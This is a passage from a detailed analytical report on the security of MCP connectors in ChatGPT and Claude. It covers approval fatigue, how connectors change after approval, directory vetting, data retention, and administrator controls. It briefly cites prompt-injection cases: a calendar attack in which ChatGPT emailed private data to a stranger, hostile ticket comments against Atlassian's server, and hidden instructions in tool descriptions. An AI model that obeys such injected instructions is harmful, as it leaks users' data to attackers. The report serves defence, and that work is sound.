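These are reasonable judgements, but neither Miyamura nor OpenAI supports them with figures on how often people approve harmful requests. A high overall approval rate wouldn't show that people approve harmful requests, because most requests are presumably harmless. Someone who gets 20 prompts a day will see about 5,000 in a working year. If five of those are attacks, a careful user who rejected only those five would still approve 99.9% of requests, compared with 100% for a user who approved everything.

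To measure fatigue, a vendor would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones in test accounts and count how many people refused the harmful ones. It could also compare refusal rates on the first day and the hundredth. This would show whether the prompts in ChatGPT and Claude protect people who use connectors every day.

In the meantime, vendors can make prompts rarer and more specific. The link rule does this by warning only about addresses that the crawler hasn't seen. A prompt for a tool call could likewise show that an email's recipient is outside the company, or that a search query includes text from another connector. The call's arguments already contain these details, but users have to find them in the JSON.

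### How often connectors change

A connector may also change after it has been approved. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 ChatGPT and Claude connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them (37%) changed, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (2026). Developers added 1,686 tools to existing connectors and rewrote the descriptions of another 1,127 tools.

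Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number of tools that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number that could delete data or change it irreversibly rose from 0 to 4. If an employee reviewed the connector in mid-May and concluded that it couldn't destroy anything, that conclusion would have been out of date by the end of June.

PromptArmor's figures apply more directly to ChatGPT and Claude than general studies of MCP servers do, because the company examined connectors for these two products. But the study doesn't show that 37% of connectors became more dangerous. Many of the changes it counted may have been harmless, such as a corrected description or a new tool that customers had asked for.

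Anthropic's early advice to watch for changes in tools was impractical. PromptArmor examined 487 Claude connectors with 7,517 tools, an average of about 15 each. At that average, a person with ten connectors would have to keep track of roughly 150 tools and their descriptions.

The company found that 189 of these 487 connectors, about two in five, could pass requests on to other AI providers. If an employee asks Claude to find a meeting in Zoom, for example, Zoom may send the query to the outside models it uses. Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own infrastructure and under their own rules, and that the region a customer chooses for Claude doesn't apply to them. A company could therefore approve Claude after a thorough review and still send data to an AI provider it had never considered.

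## Who vouches for a server: directories, custom connectors and the customer's duties

OpenAI and Anthropic check servers before listing them in their directories, mainly to see whether each server does what its developer claims. Neither company guarantees that a listed server is secure. For custom connectors, they leave this check to whoever adds the server, and an ordinary user can't carry out all the duties that come with adding one.

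### How the two directories developed

Anthropic opened Claude's connectors directory in July 2025. Its FAQ from that month called the directory a "trusted place to discover quality MCP servers". Developers filled in a form, and Anthropic contacted them if it thought their server was a good fit. In August, Anthropic's *Browsing and Connecting to Tools from the Directory* described the directory as a curated collection of tools that met its quality standards.

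In April 2026, Anthropic still had one review process for everyone and ruled out any "preferred-connector designation". By June it had two levels of review. According to the June version of its *Connector verification*, Anthropic had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security", while Community connectors had passed only automated checks. A third label, Custom, marks connectors that Anthropic hasn't reviewed.

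Anthropic soon promised less about its Verified connectors. In July it still listed security first among what it reviewed in them. By October it was warning that verification "isn't a security audit". In November it wrote that it had tested these connectors' tools for quality and compatibility, and that they had met its directory policy at the time of review. The review may not have changed, but anyone who picked a Verified connector in June because of its security review now has less reason to rely on the label.

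OpenAI began accepting submissions for ChatGPT's app directory on 17 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The apps later moved into a plugin directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software company Alpic dates the changelog entry for plugins to 9 July 2026. A plugin can combine connected apps with skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*).

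Users can search for any published plugin by name or follow a link to it. Most plugins don't appear on the directory's main pages, which show only those that OpenAI selects.

### What the companies check

OpenAI does more to establish who is behind a server. Developers must verify their identity as a person or a business, and OpenAI rejects submissions under any other name, according to the November 2026 version of its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. They must also publish a code on the server's domain to prove that they control it, as OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains. An impostor who had registered a lookalike address for the ticket company would pass the domain check, but business verification should reveal that the publisher is somebody else.

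Anthropic requires developers to own or control the domains and APIs their servers connect to. But it doesn't ask for technical proof that they own the domains, so it relies more on their word.

Both companies compare tool labels with what the tools do. OpenAI asks developers to justify each label and doesn't accept `readOnlyHint` on a tool that sends messages, starts jobs or writes logs. The `run_report` tool described earlier, which emailed its report to a department, should therefore fail this check. In the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer posted a rejection that cited mismatched labels and a developer name that differed from the verified one.

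Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write, such as a general `api_request` tool that accepts GET and DELETE requests, so developers have to split it into separate tools. For listed servers, this restores some of the distinction between request types that MCP had removed. Anthropic also rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, tell Claude to call tools the user didn't request, or promote products.

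Anthropic requires OAuth for sign-ins. OpenAI's submission form supports OAuth, no sign-in or a mix of the two, and OpenAI rejects servers submitted with a token embedded in their headers.

OpenAI's data rules concern what tools return. OpenAI rejects a plugin whose tools return kinds of user data that the developer's privacy policy doesn't mention, and it tells developers to remove internal identifiers and logs from the results. Anthropic bans servers from collecting more of the conversation than they need, even for logging, and from extracting Claude's memory or chat history. A reviewer can compare a tool's output with a privacy policy but can't see the operator's logs.

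The companies also have different rules for financial transactions. Anthropic doesn't list connectors that transfer funds or carry out financial transactions unless it has agreed in writing. OpenAI lets certain plugins offer transactions such as asset trades to adults with US accounts. The user has to confirm each trade separately in a step that the financial provider controls, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

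### What the companies test

OpenAI asks for a test account, a video demonstration and eight test cases, five in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. For the ticket server, a positive case might be a question about which ticket for the March invoice is still open, which should trigger a call to `search_tickets`. A negative case might be a request for a refund, which the server can't provide. These cases can expose broken tools and careless descriptions, but a server that secretly copies every query could pass all eight.

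It isn't clear how often a person runs the tests. OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer reports that OpenAI repeatedly rejected their submission for incorrect test results, but that they found no log entries of anyone calling the server. This is one developer's account, and OpenAI's test requests may have failed before they reached the logs.

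Anthropic tests each of a connector's tools only when reviewing it for the Verified label. It scans other submissions automatically and lists them as Community connectors by default. According to Anthropic's November submission guide, developers must confirm that they have run every tool themselves and acknowledge seven policies, including those on prompt injection and the collection of conversation data.

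Two of Anthropic's pages from that month conflict on test accounts. In its review checklist, Anthropic requires credentials for a fully populated account with every submission. In the submission guide, Anthropic tells developers not to enter credentials, because a reviewer will ask for access if the connector goes to Verified review. If the guide is right, Anthropic's reviewers may never get test accounts for many Community connectors.

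Developers can't apply for the Verified label. Anthropic automatically selects connectors that seem highly useful to Claude's users and may review those more closely. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, since a flaw in a popular connector affects more people. But because the selection is based on usefulness rather than danger, a little-used connector that can delete a company's records may never get more than the scan.

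Claude can still recommend a Community connector in a conversation, because every directory entry is eligible for suggestions. Before the user connects one, Anthropic shows a reminder that it hasn't been reviewed in depth. Once it is connected, its tools have the same access as those of any other connector.

### When a listed server changes

OpenAI scans each published MCP server daily and compares its tools with the definitions it last approved. If the ticket company adds a tool called `merge_tickets`, gives `search_tickets` a new argument and removes `close_ticket`, OpenAI removes `close_ticket` from ChatGPT immediately after the next scan. The new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and `search_tickets` keeps its old definition until its update passes. OpenAI can therefore hold back one tool while the others keep working, whereas in 2023 it delisted a whole plugin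 if its manifest had changed.

OpenAI acknowledges that changes on the server take effect before a scan can find them. The scan compares only definitions, so it would miss a change like the one in postmark-mcp.

Moving a plugin's server to another domain requires a new submission. OpenAI's two November pages give conflicting rules for smaller URL changes. According to one, a developer can change the path after the domain by submitting a new version, but according to the other, any URL change has to go through support.

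Anthropic lets listed servers change more freely. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers can add or change tools without resubmitting the server, and there is "no scheduled re-review". Claude picks up the new tools the next time it connects. Yet in the Software Directory Policy of 15 April, Anthropic (2026) says it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews", a promise it had already made in the previous version of the policy.

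The two statements are compatible if the ongoing reviews are occasional or follow complaints. Anthropic's directory terms allow it to test a listed server at any time but don't oblige it to monitor the server. A connector can therefore keep its Verified checkmark after its developer adds tools that Anthropic has never tested. However, Anthropic says that changing a connector's display name does require another review.

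The labels can also change or disappear. If a provider moves its listed server to a new address, existing users stay connected to the old one, and Claude relabels their connector as Custom. Conversely, when an organisation adds a custom connector on a domain that matches a directory listing, Claude shows the listed service's name and branding instead of the Custom label. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* gives the example of a workspace address at Workato, an automation service. An employee who sees the familiar brand may reasonably assume that Anthropic has reviewed the tools.

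### Removal from a directory

OpenAI may remove plugins that are inactive or unstable or that break its rules, and it reserves the right to remove any plugin without notice. It reviews reports from users, and developers can appeal a removal by replying to the email about it. Anthropic may delist a connector at any time for any reason. Its terms don't mention an appeal.

Removing a connector from Anthropic's directory makes it harder to find but doesn't necessarily stop people from using it. Anyone with the server's address can still add it to Claude as a custom connector. To protect users from a malicious server, Anthropic would also have to block connections to it. The directory terms cover only removal from the listings and don't explain what happens to people who are already connected.

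### What custom connectors ask of people

Custom connectors run on the same Anthropic infrastructure as listed ones but skip the review. Anthropic supports using both for one service, so a developer can list a connector with safe defaults and give enterprise customers a separate address that offers "elevated permissions". The ticket company might list a server that only searches and give large customers another that can delete tickets. Those customers may well need the extra tools, but Anthropic's review doesn't cover the server that can delete tickets.

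In their current documents, both companies ask people to judge custom servers for themselves. Anthropic's main advice is in the November help page and an October guide, where it separates precautions before connecting from those during use. OpenAI's October help page for organisations also gives customers the broader duty of verifying that a server is safe and appropriate before they publish it to colleagues.

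| Duty | What an ordinary user can do | What usually remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the operator | Find the server's address on the service's own website | Inspect the operator's security |
| Read the requested permissions | Refuse a sign-in that asks for too much | Narrow the permissions if the service offers no choice |
| Review tool calls | Check the recipient, text and other arguments | See what the server does with them |
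| Watch for odd behaviour | Notice an unexpected result or a new tool | Detect a change in the server's code |
| Confirm that the server is suitable | Read its privacy policy | Decide whether it meets an employer's legal duties |

Even an honest server may receive broader permissions than it needs. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude requests the scopes that a connector advertises. If the connector advertises none, Claude requests those published by the sign-in service, which may be too broad. A user who notices can refuse, but many people will probably assume that the application needs every permission listed.

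Some organisations use a fixed API key instead of individual sign-ins. Everyone who uses the connector then has the key's access, so a junior employee could reach records that their own account couldn't open. Anthropic advises organisations to choose a key limited to what members should access. The person who sets up the connector has to do this, because members can block individual tools, such as `close_ticket`, but can't narrow the key's access.

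OpenAI also tells organisations to ensure that "all technical, usage and policy checks pass" before they deploy a custom app, but its help page doesn't list those checks. They might include a security review, a contract with the operator and advice on whether the law permits the transfer of customers' data. An employee can't complete such checks by reading a permission screen.

Larger organisations can do this work centrally. Dartmouth College treats each Claude connector as a new flow of data and reviews its security and compliance with university policy. After approval, other users can install the connector without another review unless its scope changes. Someone has to notice that change, and connectors can change quickly. Dropbox's tripled its number of tools in about six weeks. Pluto Security writes that people who want to adopt these tools responsibly are "largely on their own" in evaluating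 risk. Pluto is a security company promoting its own database of connectors, but OpenAI and Anthropic do leave organisations to vet custom servers themselves.

### What happens to data after it reaches the server

Under its own terms, an operator can keep the data it receives. According to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant conversation content and the user's IP address, device information and approximate location. If the user has turned on memory, the app may also receive relevant memories. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, apps receive only what ChatGPT includes in a particular request, not a general feed of the user's memories.

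The vendor also keeps a copy of the data. Anthropic logs the arguments and results of tool calls. In April 2026 it wrote that it didn't train models on data from Team and Enterprise accounts, and that it trained on consumers' data only if they opted in. OpenAI doesn't train on information from apps in organisations' accounts by default. On personal plans, it may do so if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" turned on.

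These settings apply only to the vendor's copy of the data. If the ticket company's terms let it train its own model on customers' searches, turning off the setting in ChatGPT won't prevent that.

Disconnecting a connector doesn't delete data already shared through it. Anthropic deletes its stored access token when a user disconnects, which prevents new access with that token. In ChatGPT, existing chats, saved files and memories remain until the user deletes them separately. The ticket company's own deletion rules apply to anything it saved in its systems.

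Choosing a region has similar limits, since Anthropic's regional setting doesn't cover connected services. A German company could keep its Claude data in Europe and still send a customer's complaint to a server in the United States. At OpenAI, the location of content that ChatGPT indexes in advance depends on the app, the type of connection and how the workspace is configured. An administrator therefore has to check each connector rather than rely on one setting for the whole account.

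Some API customers have zero data retention arrangements, under which Anthropic agrees not to keep their data after returning a response. These arrangements don't cover the MCP connector. Anthropic retains its tool definitions and results under the standard policy, even if the developer chose a trustworthy server that keeps nothing.

Anthropic also lists the API connector as ineligible for use under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. A clinic that wants to connect Claude to its appointment system would have to keep patients' information out of requests that use the connector, or connect the system another way that meets its obligations, even if it has checked the appointment system's security.

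OpenAI has a narrower exclusion, which applies to tasks that ChatGPT starts when a connected app reports an event, such as a new email. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, these tasks are off by default, and OpenAI doesn't cover them in its business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires for companies that handle patient data on a provider's behalf. OpenAI tells customers not to use them for protected health information. This doesn't exclude every connected app from healthcare use, but a hospital has to check which features its contract covers.

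The directory terms require the developer to follow a privacy policy and to cover Anthropic for claims that arise from the software. The developer makes these promises to Anthropic, so they offer patients and other users limited help. A user whose data the operator misuses would probably have to rely on the operator's own terms or on the law.

### Who should do the vetting?

Leaving custom servers to customers keeps the system open. A small developer can offer a useful service without waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which promises a review time. This openness also prevents either company from using a review to exclude a competitor. These are good reasons to let people connect unlisted servers, but they don't rule out having the vendor run the same automated checks on a custom server before connecting to it. A scan needn't involve a queue or a decision about whether the service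 belongs in the directory.

The case is stronger for private servers. A hospital may build a server for its appointment system and limit it to people inside the hospital. A reviewer at OpenAI would need access to the system, and still wouldn't know which staff should see which appointments. The hospital knows this and is legally responsible, so OpenAI is sensible to direct private servers to custom connections instead of the public directory. But a subscriber who pastes in a stranger's server address has neither the hospital's knowledge nor its staff.

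The number of tools is a fairly weak reason for vendors not to test them. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Claude's public directory on 19 June. Even the 7,517 tools in PromptArmor's larger sample would take only about 1,250 hours to test at ten minutes each, or roughly three weeks for ten full-time reviewers. PromptArmor found that developers added or redescribed 2,813 tools across Claude and ChatGPT over six weeks. Retesting those at the same rate would have taken about 470 hours, which two full-time reviewers could almost have managed in that time.

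A ten-minute test wouldn't find a hidden copy of the data or a flaw like Asana's, and a proper security audit would take far longer. The number of custom servers may also be much larger. But companies of this size could probably afford basic functional tests of every listed tool, and without them each customer would have to run its own.

The best argument for more vetting by vendors is that they see how a server behaves across all its users. Since 8 June 2026, Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* (2026) has offered developers figures on active users, tool calls, errors and delays. Anthropic measures many of these at a proxy that Claude's requests pass through. If a shipping server began to receive whole emails instead of short tracking queries, one user might not notice, but a vendor could spot the change across thousands of accounts and cut off the server for all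 of them.

One good reply is that the figures Anthropic shows to developers measure reliability, and a server that secretly copies data can be fast and free of errors. Another is that looking for suspicious arguments in tool calls would require the vendor to analyse what its customers send, which may include trade secrets or medical details. Some customers would reasonably object to that, even though the vendor already handles the data to make the call.

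Checking for changed tools avoids the second problem because the vendor only has to read what the server advertises. OpenAI does this every day for listed servers. Anthropic could do something similar, since it already lets API developers pin a server's tool list. If Claude paused a changed tool and showed its old and new descriptions, a user could decide whether to keep it without remembering how it worked before.

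Vendors should therefore run the checks whose results are the same for every customer, such as whether a domain is known to be malicious, whether a tool's description contains hidden instructions and whether the tool has changed. OpenAI already runs some of these checks on custom servers, although it says it doesn't vet them. Customers should decide whether a particular server suits their data and legal duties, since the vendor can't decide that for them. The vendor can tell customers when a server they approved has changed.

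## Administrator controls for organisations, late 2025 to 2026

An administrator can decide which connectors are available across an organisation's account and which of their tools may make changes. The vendor's cloud enforces these settings, so they apply even if an employee would have approved a harmful call. Anthropic offers tool limits on both of its plans for organisations. OpenAI reserves several controls, including roles and logs of tool calls, for Enterprise and Edu. Its Business workspaces start with more connectors on and have fewer ways to restrict them.

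### What is on from the start

ChatGPT's listed connectors, which OpenAI calls apps, are on by default in Business workspaces. In July 2026, all apps in Enterprise and Edu workspaces were off until an administrator enabled them, according to OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a partly Malay copy of a help page. By September, new workspaces started with a selected set of apps on and the others generally off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Existing workspaces kept their settings, and the change doesn't apply to Healthcare workspaces. OpenAI doesn't name the selected apps on that page, so administrators of new workspaces have to look them up in the settings.

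| Plan and date | Listed connectors if nobody changes the settings |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business, July to December 2026 | On |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, July 2026 | Off |
| New ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, from September 2026 | A selected set on, others generally off |
| Claude Team and Enterprise, November 2026 | Off until an owner adds them |

Most apps can't read an employee's data until that employee signs in to the service, so the Business default exposes little by itself and suits a firm of five with no IT staff. In a firm of fifty, though, an employee could connect the company's files before anyone considers whether ChatGPT should have access to them. The default also covers some powerful tools, including Google Drive's actions for Docs, Sheets and Slides, which are on in Business but off in Enterprise and Edu.

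Business administrators can turn off up to 25 plugins at a time. If apps that OpenAI lists later are also on by default, as its wording suggests, an administrator who wants a short allowlist has to keep checking for new apps and turning them off.

### Publishing a custom connector in ChatGPT

Only administrators and owners can publish a custom connector to a workspace. In Enterprise and Edu, but not Business, they can let selected members create and test one first.

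Suppose a developer in the support department connects the ticket server by adding its address, then tries `search_tickets` and `close_ticket` in a private conversation. An administrator opens her draft, reviews OpenAI's safety warnings and publishes it. OpenAI's help page, in its October 2026 version, says that Enterprise and Edu administrators can also choose which actions to enable and which groups can use them before publishing. On those plans, the administrator could give the support department `search_tickets` and leave `close_ticket` off.

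Under this arrangement, the person who wants a connector doesn't have to be the one who approves it. But OpenAI's instructions don't require two people, and an administrator can create, test and publish a connector alone. Publishing controls only what colleagues can use. The developer can already send company data to the server during the private test, so the administrator needs to trust the developer's judgement before granting permission to create connectors.

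### Roles in ChatGPT

Enterprise and Edu owners can create custom roles, each with its own permissions, and assign them to people or groups. Administrators may be able to edit an existing role but can't assign it. In Business workspaces, an administrator can only turn an app on or off for everyone.

Each permission in a role is usually set to On, Off or Default, and Default follows the workspace's setting. A person with several roles has access if any one of them allows it, according to the December 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. Suppose a company turns Linear, an issue tracker, off in its Contractors role but on in its Engineering role. A contractor with both roles can use Linear. To prevent this, an owner has to take away the contractor's Engineering role or turn Linear off in that role too.

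The additive rule matters most in organisations with many overlapping groups. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu*, a guide from December 2025, recommends that universities sync large groups, such as students and faculty, from their identity systems and let ChatGPT administrators assign some roles manually in urgent cases. Adding an ordinary role can quickly give a student access, but it can't remove access the student already has through a synced group.

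Role settings for plugins are separate from those for the apps inside them. A member may have a plugin installed but be unable to use its app because the app isn't enabled for any of the member's roles.

### Switches for single actions

For many apps, an administrator can turn read and write actions on or off, as groups or one by one. For actions that a developer adds later, the administrator can choose to enable all of them, only the reads, or none. Choosing none doesn't turn off actions that are already on, according to the December 2026 version of OpenAI's administrator page.

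OpenAI wrote in its June 2026 whitepaper that when an administrator selects both reads and writes, ChatGPT also selects the option to enable every new action. Unless the administrator changes that option, future write tools will be enabled without their review. Under this setting, a connector that grew as Dropbox's did would have gained seven write tools without any decision by the administrator. If the administrator had allowed only new reads, those tools would have stayed off, as long as OpenAI classified them correctly.

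Some apps don't have action switches, so administrators can only allow or block the whole app. OpenAI's documentation is unclear about how much control Business administrators have. Its October page describes switches for custom connectors as an Enterprise and Edu feature, while its December page describes action switches without limiting them to a plan. Business administrators may therefore have switches for listed apps but not for custom ones.

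The whitepaper also describes parameter constraints, a more precise control that lets Enterprise administrators set rules for the arguments in a tool call. An administrator could allow `send_email` only if the recipient's address belongs to the company, or allow a GitHub tool to fetch issues only from the company's repositories. ChatGPT enforces these rules and gives them to the model, so the model can explain why a request won't work.

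Even if the user had clicked approve, a constraint on recipients would have stopped the calendar attack described earlier, in which ChatGPT emailed private information to a stranger. It would do less about the shipping query that mentioned a two-million-euro contract, because that query went to the correct recipient. The problem was in the query's free text, which is hard to restrict with a rule without also blocking ordinary searches.

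For some apps, administrators can also limit the content that ChatGPT can access. For example, they can block whole shared drives in Google Drive or exclude Outlook emails with certain sensitivity labels. An empty list of allowed shared drives blocks every shared drive, but an empty list of allowed email domains lets employees connect accounts from any domain. An administrator who assumes that both lists work the same way may allow accounts from any domain by mistake.

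### The frozen snapshot

When an administrator approves a custom connector, ChatGPT saves a copy of its tools and their inputs, which OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot. Later changes on the server don't take effect in the workspace until an administrator reviews and publishes them. This resembles the pinned tool list in Anthropic's API, except that the approval covers a whole workspace.

Suppose the ticket server's operator adds a `merge_tickets` tool, adds an optional argument to `search_tickets` and renames a required argument of `close_ticket`. `merge_tickets` doesn't appear in ChatGPT. `search_tickets` probably keeps working, because calls in the old form are still valid. `close_ticket` may start to return errors, because ChatGPT still sends the argument under its old name.

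To update the snapshot, an administrator selects Refresh in the workspace's app settings. On Enterprise and Edu, new actions are off by default, and ChatGPT shows a diff of what was added to and removed from existing ones. The administrator can then see that `close_ticket` has a renamed argument and decide whether to accept the change. Refreshing requires permission to manage the app and a working connection to the server.

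OpenAI doesn't notify administrators when a server no longer matches its snapshot, and the error messages don't suggest an update. The administrator may hear about the change from an employee who can't close tickets, or not at all if the change doesn't cause errors. Unapproved tools stay blocked in the meantime, but an administrator under pressure to get the connector working again may not read the diff carefully.

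OpenAI could notify administrators that a connector needs review with little extra work, since it already scans listed servers every day for changed tools. Like a pinned list, the snapshot doesn't cover the code behind the tools.

### Owners, requests and tool limits in Claude

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to add a connector before members can use it. In a training course from August 2026, Anthropic describes three conditions for access: the organisation has the connector, the member's role includes it, and the member has connected an account. Owners control the first two, and by default the member controls the third.

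Members can request another connector from its directory page. An owner can approve the request, decline it, or decline it and block further requests. In November 2026, requests were on by default for Team and off for Enterprise. The request process doesn't include a review of the connector, so the organisation has to do its own. Syracuse University's *Requesting a Claude Connector* explains that Microsoft 365 and Atlassian are already available to everyone there, while some other connectors need review and approval first.

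Owners on Team and Enterprise plans can set each tool, or a whole category such as write and delete tools, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". The setting applies to everyone who uses the connector, and members can't override it, according to the November version of Anthropic's help page on connectors. This is an advantage for smaller organisations, because Team customers get the same basic protection against writes as Enterprise customers. Anthropic doesn't explain there which setting applies to tools a server adds later, so an owner who blocks individual tools should recheck the list periodically.

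Enterprise owners can also limit tools through custom roles. If the role and the organisation have different settings, Claude applies the stricter one. In ChatGPT, by contrast, a role can grant a permission that is off in the workspace's defaults. Claude's rule is safer for bans because no role can undo one by accident.

Role limits apply only to members whose role is "Custom", so an owner who tests a connector with their own account may be able to use tools that staff can't. According to Anthropic's guide to planning roles, the limits also cover only connectors that an owner has added and connected with administrator credentials.

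Anthropic recommends that most groups start with read access and get write access only when a regular task needs it. It suggests that the person responsible for the data approve each write permission. Starting with read access also avoids the disruption of removing write access later, which breaks any workflows people have built on it.

File transfers with connectors, a beta feature, are off until an owner turns on uploads, downloads or both. Owners can also stop members from sharing chats that use connectors, which could otherwise reveal a file's content to colleagues who can't open the file.

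### Company accounts in personal chats

These settings apply only inside the organisation's own account. Bold Security found that an employee may be able to link the company's Slack to a personal Claude account, which the administrator cannot control. Both vendors now offer a partial fix that recognises the company's email domain.

In Claude Enterprise, an owner can prove that the company controls its domain, such as acme.com. The owner can then stop outside Claude accounts from connecting supported services with an acme.com address, according to Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise*. An employee who tries to link the company's Slack to a personal Claude account sees a message saying to use the company's account instead. In June 2026, the restriction worked only for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Microsoft 365, Slack and Smartsheet, according to PromptArmor's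 *How to prevent use of Claude personal accounts in your org*.

ChatGPT has a similar restriction for Enterprise customers, but they have to ask OpenAI's support team to turn it on. In December 2026 it covered 29 apps, including Linear, Notion and GitHub. It blocks only new connections, so if an employee has already linked the company's Linear account to a personal ChatGPT account, that link keeps working after the company turns on the restriction.

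Neither restriction is available to ChatGPT Business or Claude Team customers. Both also depend on the connected account's email address, so a freelancer who signs in to the company's Linear with a private address wouldn't trigger them.

ChatGPT administrators can also list the email domains that members may use with a particular app, to keep employees from connecting private accounts to the company's workspace. This helps prevent someone from copying a company document into a private Google Drive by mistake.

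### Sign-in through the company's identity provider

In June 2026, Anthropic began a beta that lets a company's identity provider, the service that manages employees' logins, authorise connectors for them. *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* announced the beta for Team and Enterprise plans, with Okta as the only identity provider. An administrator sets up a connector once, and it is ready when employees first log in.

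Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* explains that a signed statement from the identity provider, vouching for the employee, replaces the usual OAuth consent screen. Claude sends the statement to the connector's authorisation server, which checks it and returns an access token. The method is an open extension of MCP, so other applications and identity providers can adopt it.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say the old method doesn't scale, because every employee has to authorise every server separately. Supabase (2026), a database service, says that before the change only an organisation's owners could authorise its connection to Claude. In Anthropic's announcement, Supabase's security chief says the workaround was to give everyone on the team a personal access token. With the new method, Supabase limits each employee to the projects and permissions they already have.

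The feature left beta on 24 August 2026, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026), and Supabase announced general availability for its own connector the same day. In early November, Anthropic's page about the feature listed it as generally available, but on 25 November its general page on connectors still listed it as a beta. The general page is probably out of date on this point, since the other covers the feature in detail and matches the WorkOS and Supabase announcements.

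By November, ten connectors supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. Okta was still the only identity provider. An administrator can choose which roles get a connector and which permissions Claude may request, then narrow those permissions for particular roles.

An administrator who knows the service decides once whether to approve a connector's access, so employees no longer have to judge a consent screen that many would have clicked through. But a mistake then affects everyone in the selected roles, and employees have one less chance to notice that a connector requests too much access.

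Anthropic writes that removing someone in the identity provider removes their connector access "at the same time", but also that existing sessions last until the access token expires or someone revokes it. If a token lasts eight hours and an employee changes departments at noon, Claude might still reach the old department's data until the evening. Anthropic suggests shorter token lifetimes, which don't inconvenience employees because tokens renew in the background.

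If a connector allows both methods, Claude tries the identity provider first and, if that fails, asks the employee to sign in individually. This keeps people working during an outage. It may also let in someone the identity provider has deliberately refused, because Anthropic doesn't distinguish refusals from outages in its description. A company that relies on the identity provider to keep people out should require that method and turn off individual sign-in.

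### Servers on a private network

ChatGPT and Claude call servers from the vendors' clouds, so a server on a company's internal network is normally out of reach. OpenAI's solution is the Secure MCP Tunnel, which works like this:

1. Someone with permission to manage tunnels creates an address for the tunnel in OpenAI's cloud.
2. The company runs a small program, `tunnel-client`, on a machine that can reach the private server.
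3. ChatGPT sends a tool call to the tunnel's address, where it waits in a queue.
4. The program collects the call over an outgoing connection, passes it to the server and sends back the result.

The company doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic, because the program starts every connection. But somebody has to keep the program running, because calls fail when it stops. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel*, each call has 120 seconds to finish, including its time in the queue. By default, each application can send 600 requests a minute through a tunnel. Three hundred employees would reach that limit if each triggered two calls a minute.

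Creating a tunnel and adding the server to ChatGPT require separate permissions. The first comes from the company's developer account with OpenAI and the second from its ChatGPT workspace, so two different administrators may need to grant them. A private server still needs its own access rules, because the tunnel only carries the traffic.

In its November help page, Anthropic suggests a simpler approach, in which the organisation lets traffic from Anthropic's published IP addresses through its firewall. Anthropic calls this an "outbound-only" connection, which seems to be a mistake, because the firewall has to accept incoming connections from Anthropic's cloud to the server. Anthropic refers readers to another page for other private-network options.

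An IP allowlist keeps out most of the internet but doesn't identify the customer. Other people's Claude accounts call servers from the same IP addresses, so a stranger who learns the server's URL could try to add it as a custom connector. The server has to check each user's token to stop them. OpenAI also publishes its IP ranges and can present a certificate that identifies the caller as ChatGPT. The certificate is harder to fake than an IP address, but it doesn't identify the customer either, and OpenAI recommends using OAuth alongside it.

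Keeping a server private does little to prevent prompt injection. If an internal ticket system contains customer complaints, the model reads the same text whether it arrives through a tunnel or over the public internet.

### Logs of tool calls

Enterprise and Edu administrators can export records of what ChatGPT sent to an app and what the app returned. Each record in the June whitepaper's format includes the employee's email address, the app, the conversation and the time. The request record also contains the arguments, so a security team could find the shipping query and see who had caused it. OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of records within 30 minutes, so administrators can use them to investigate a call but not to stop it.

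OpenAI keeps these files for only 30 days and can't recreate older ones. Asana's data exposure lasted about five weeks. After a similar incident, a company that hadn't saved its own copies would be missing the files from the first few days.

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its logs included all app calls. By November, it was warning that coverage depends on the app, the product and the workspace's configuration, and advising customers to confirm it for each app. Business customers don't get these log exports. If one of their connected services is breached, they may have to rely on that service's own logs to find out what ChatGPT retrieved.

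For private servers, these records don't include the tunnel's own traffic, but ChatGPT's normal app records still apply. The company can also log every call on its own server.

Anthropic also offers audit logs for Claude. Excerpts from its help centre in June 2025 list sign-ins and domain settings among the recorded events. That list is too old and too general to show whether an administrator can now see individual connector calls.

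### Lockdown Mode for selected staff

In managed ChatGPT workspaces, administrators turn on Lockdown Mode by creating a special role and assigning people to it. A finance team or a group of executives could have the mode while everyone else keeps the normal features. Lockdown Mode is the exception to the additive rule, because another role can't restore what a Lockdown Mode role restricts. To lift the restriction, an owner has to remove the person from the restricted role.

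OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off deep research and agent mode and limits web browsing to stored pages, but administrators choose which connectors and actions remain. The December 2026 version of OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises against any use of untrusted apps in this mode. It treats reads from trusted apps as a medium risk because they can supply sensitive data, even if they aren't an obvious way to send it out.

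OpenAI rates the risk of write actions in trusted apps by who can see the result. A calendar entry that only the employee can read is a medium risk. A comment on a support ticket is a high risk if the customer can read it, as in the attack on Atlassian's server. This test is more useful than dividing actions into reads and writes, but the administrator has to know who can see each ticket, calendar or folder.

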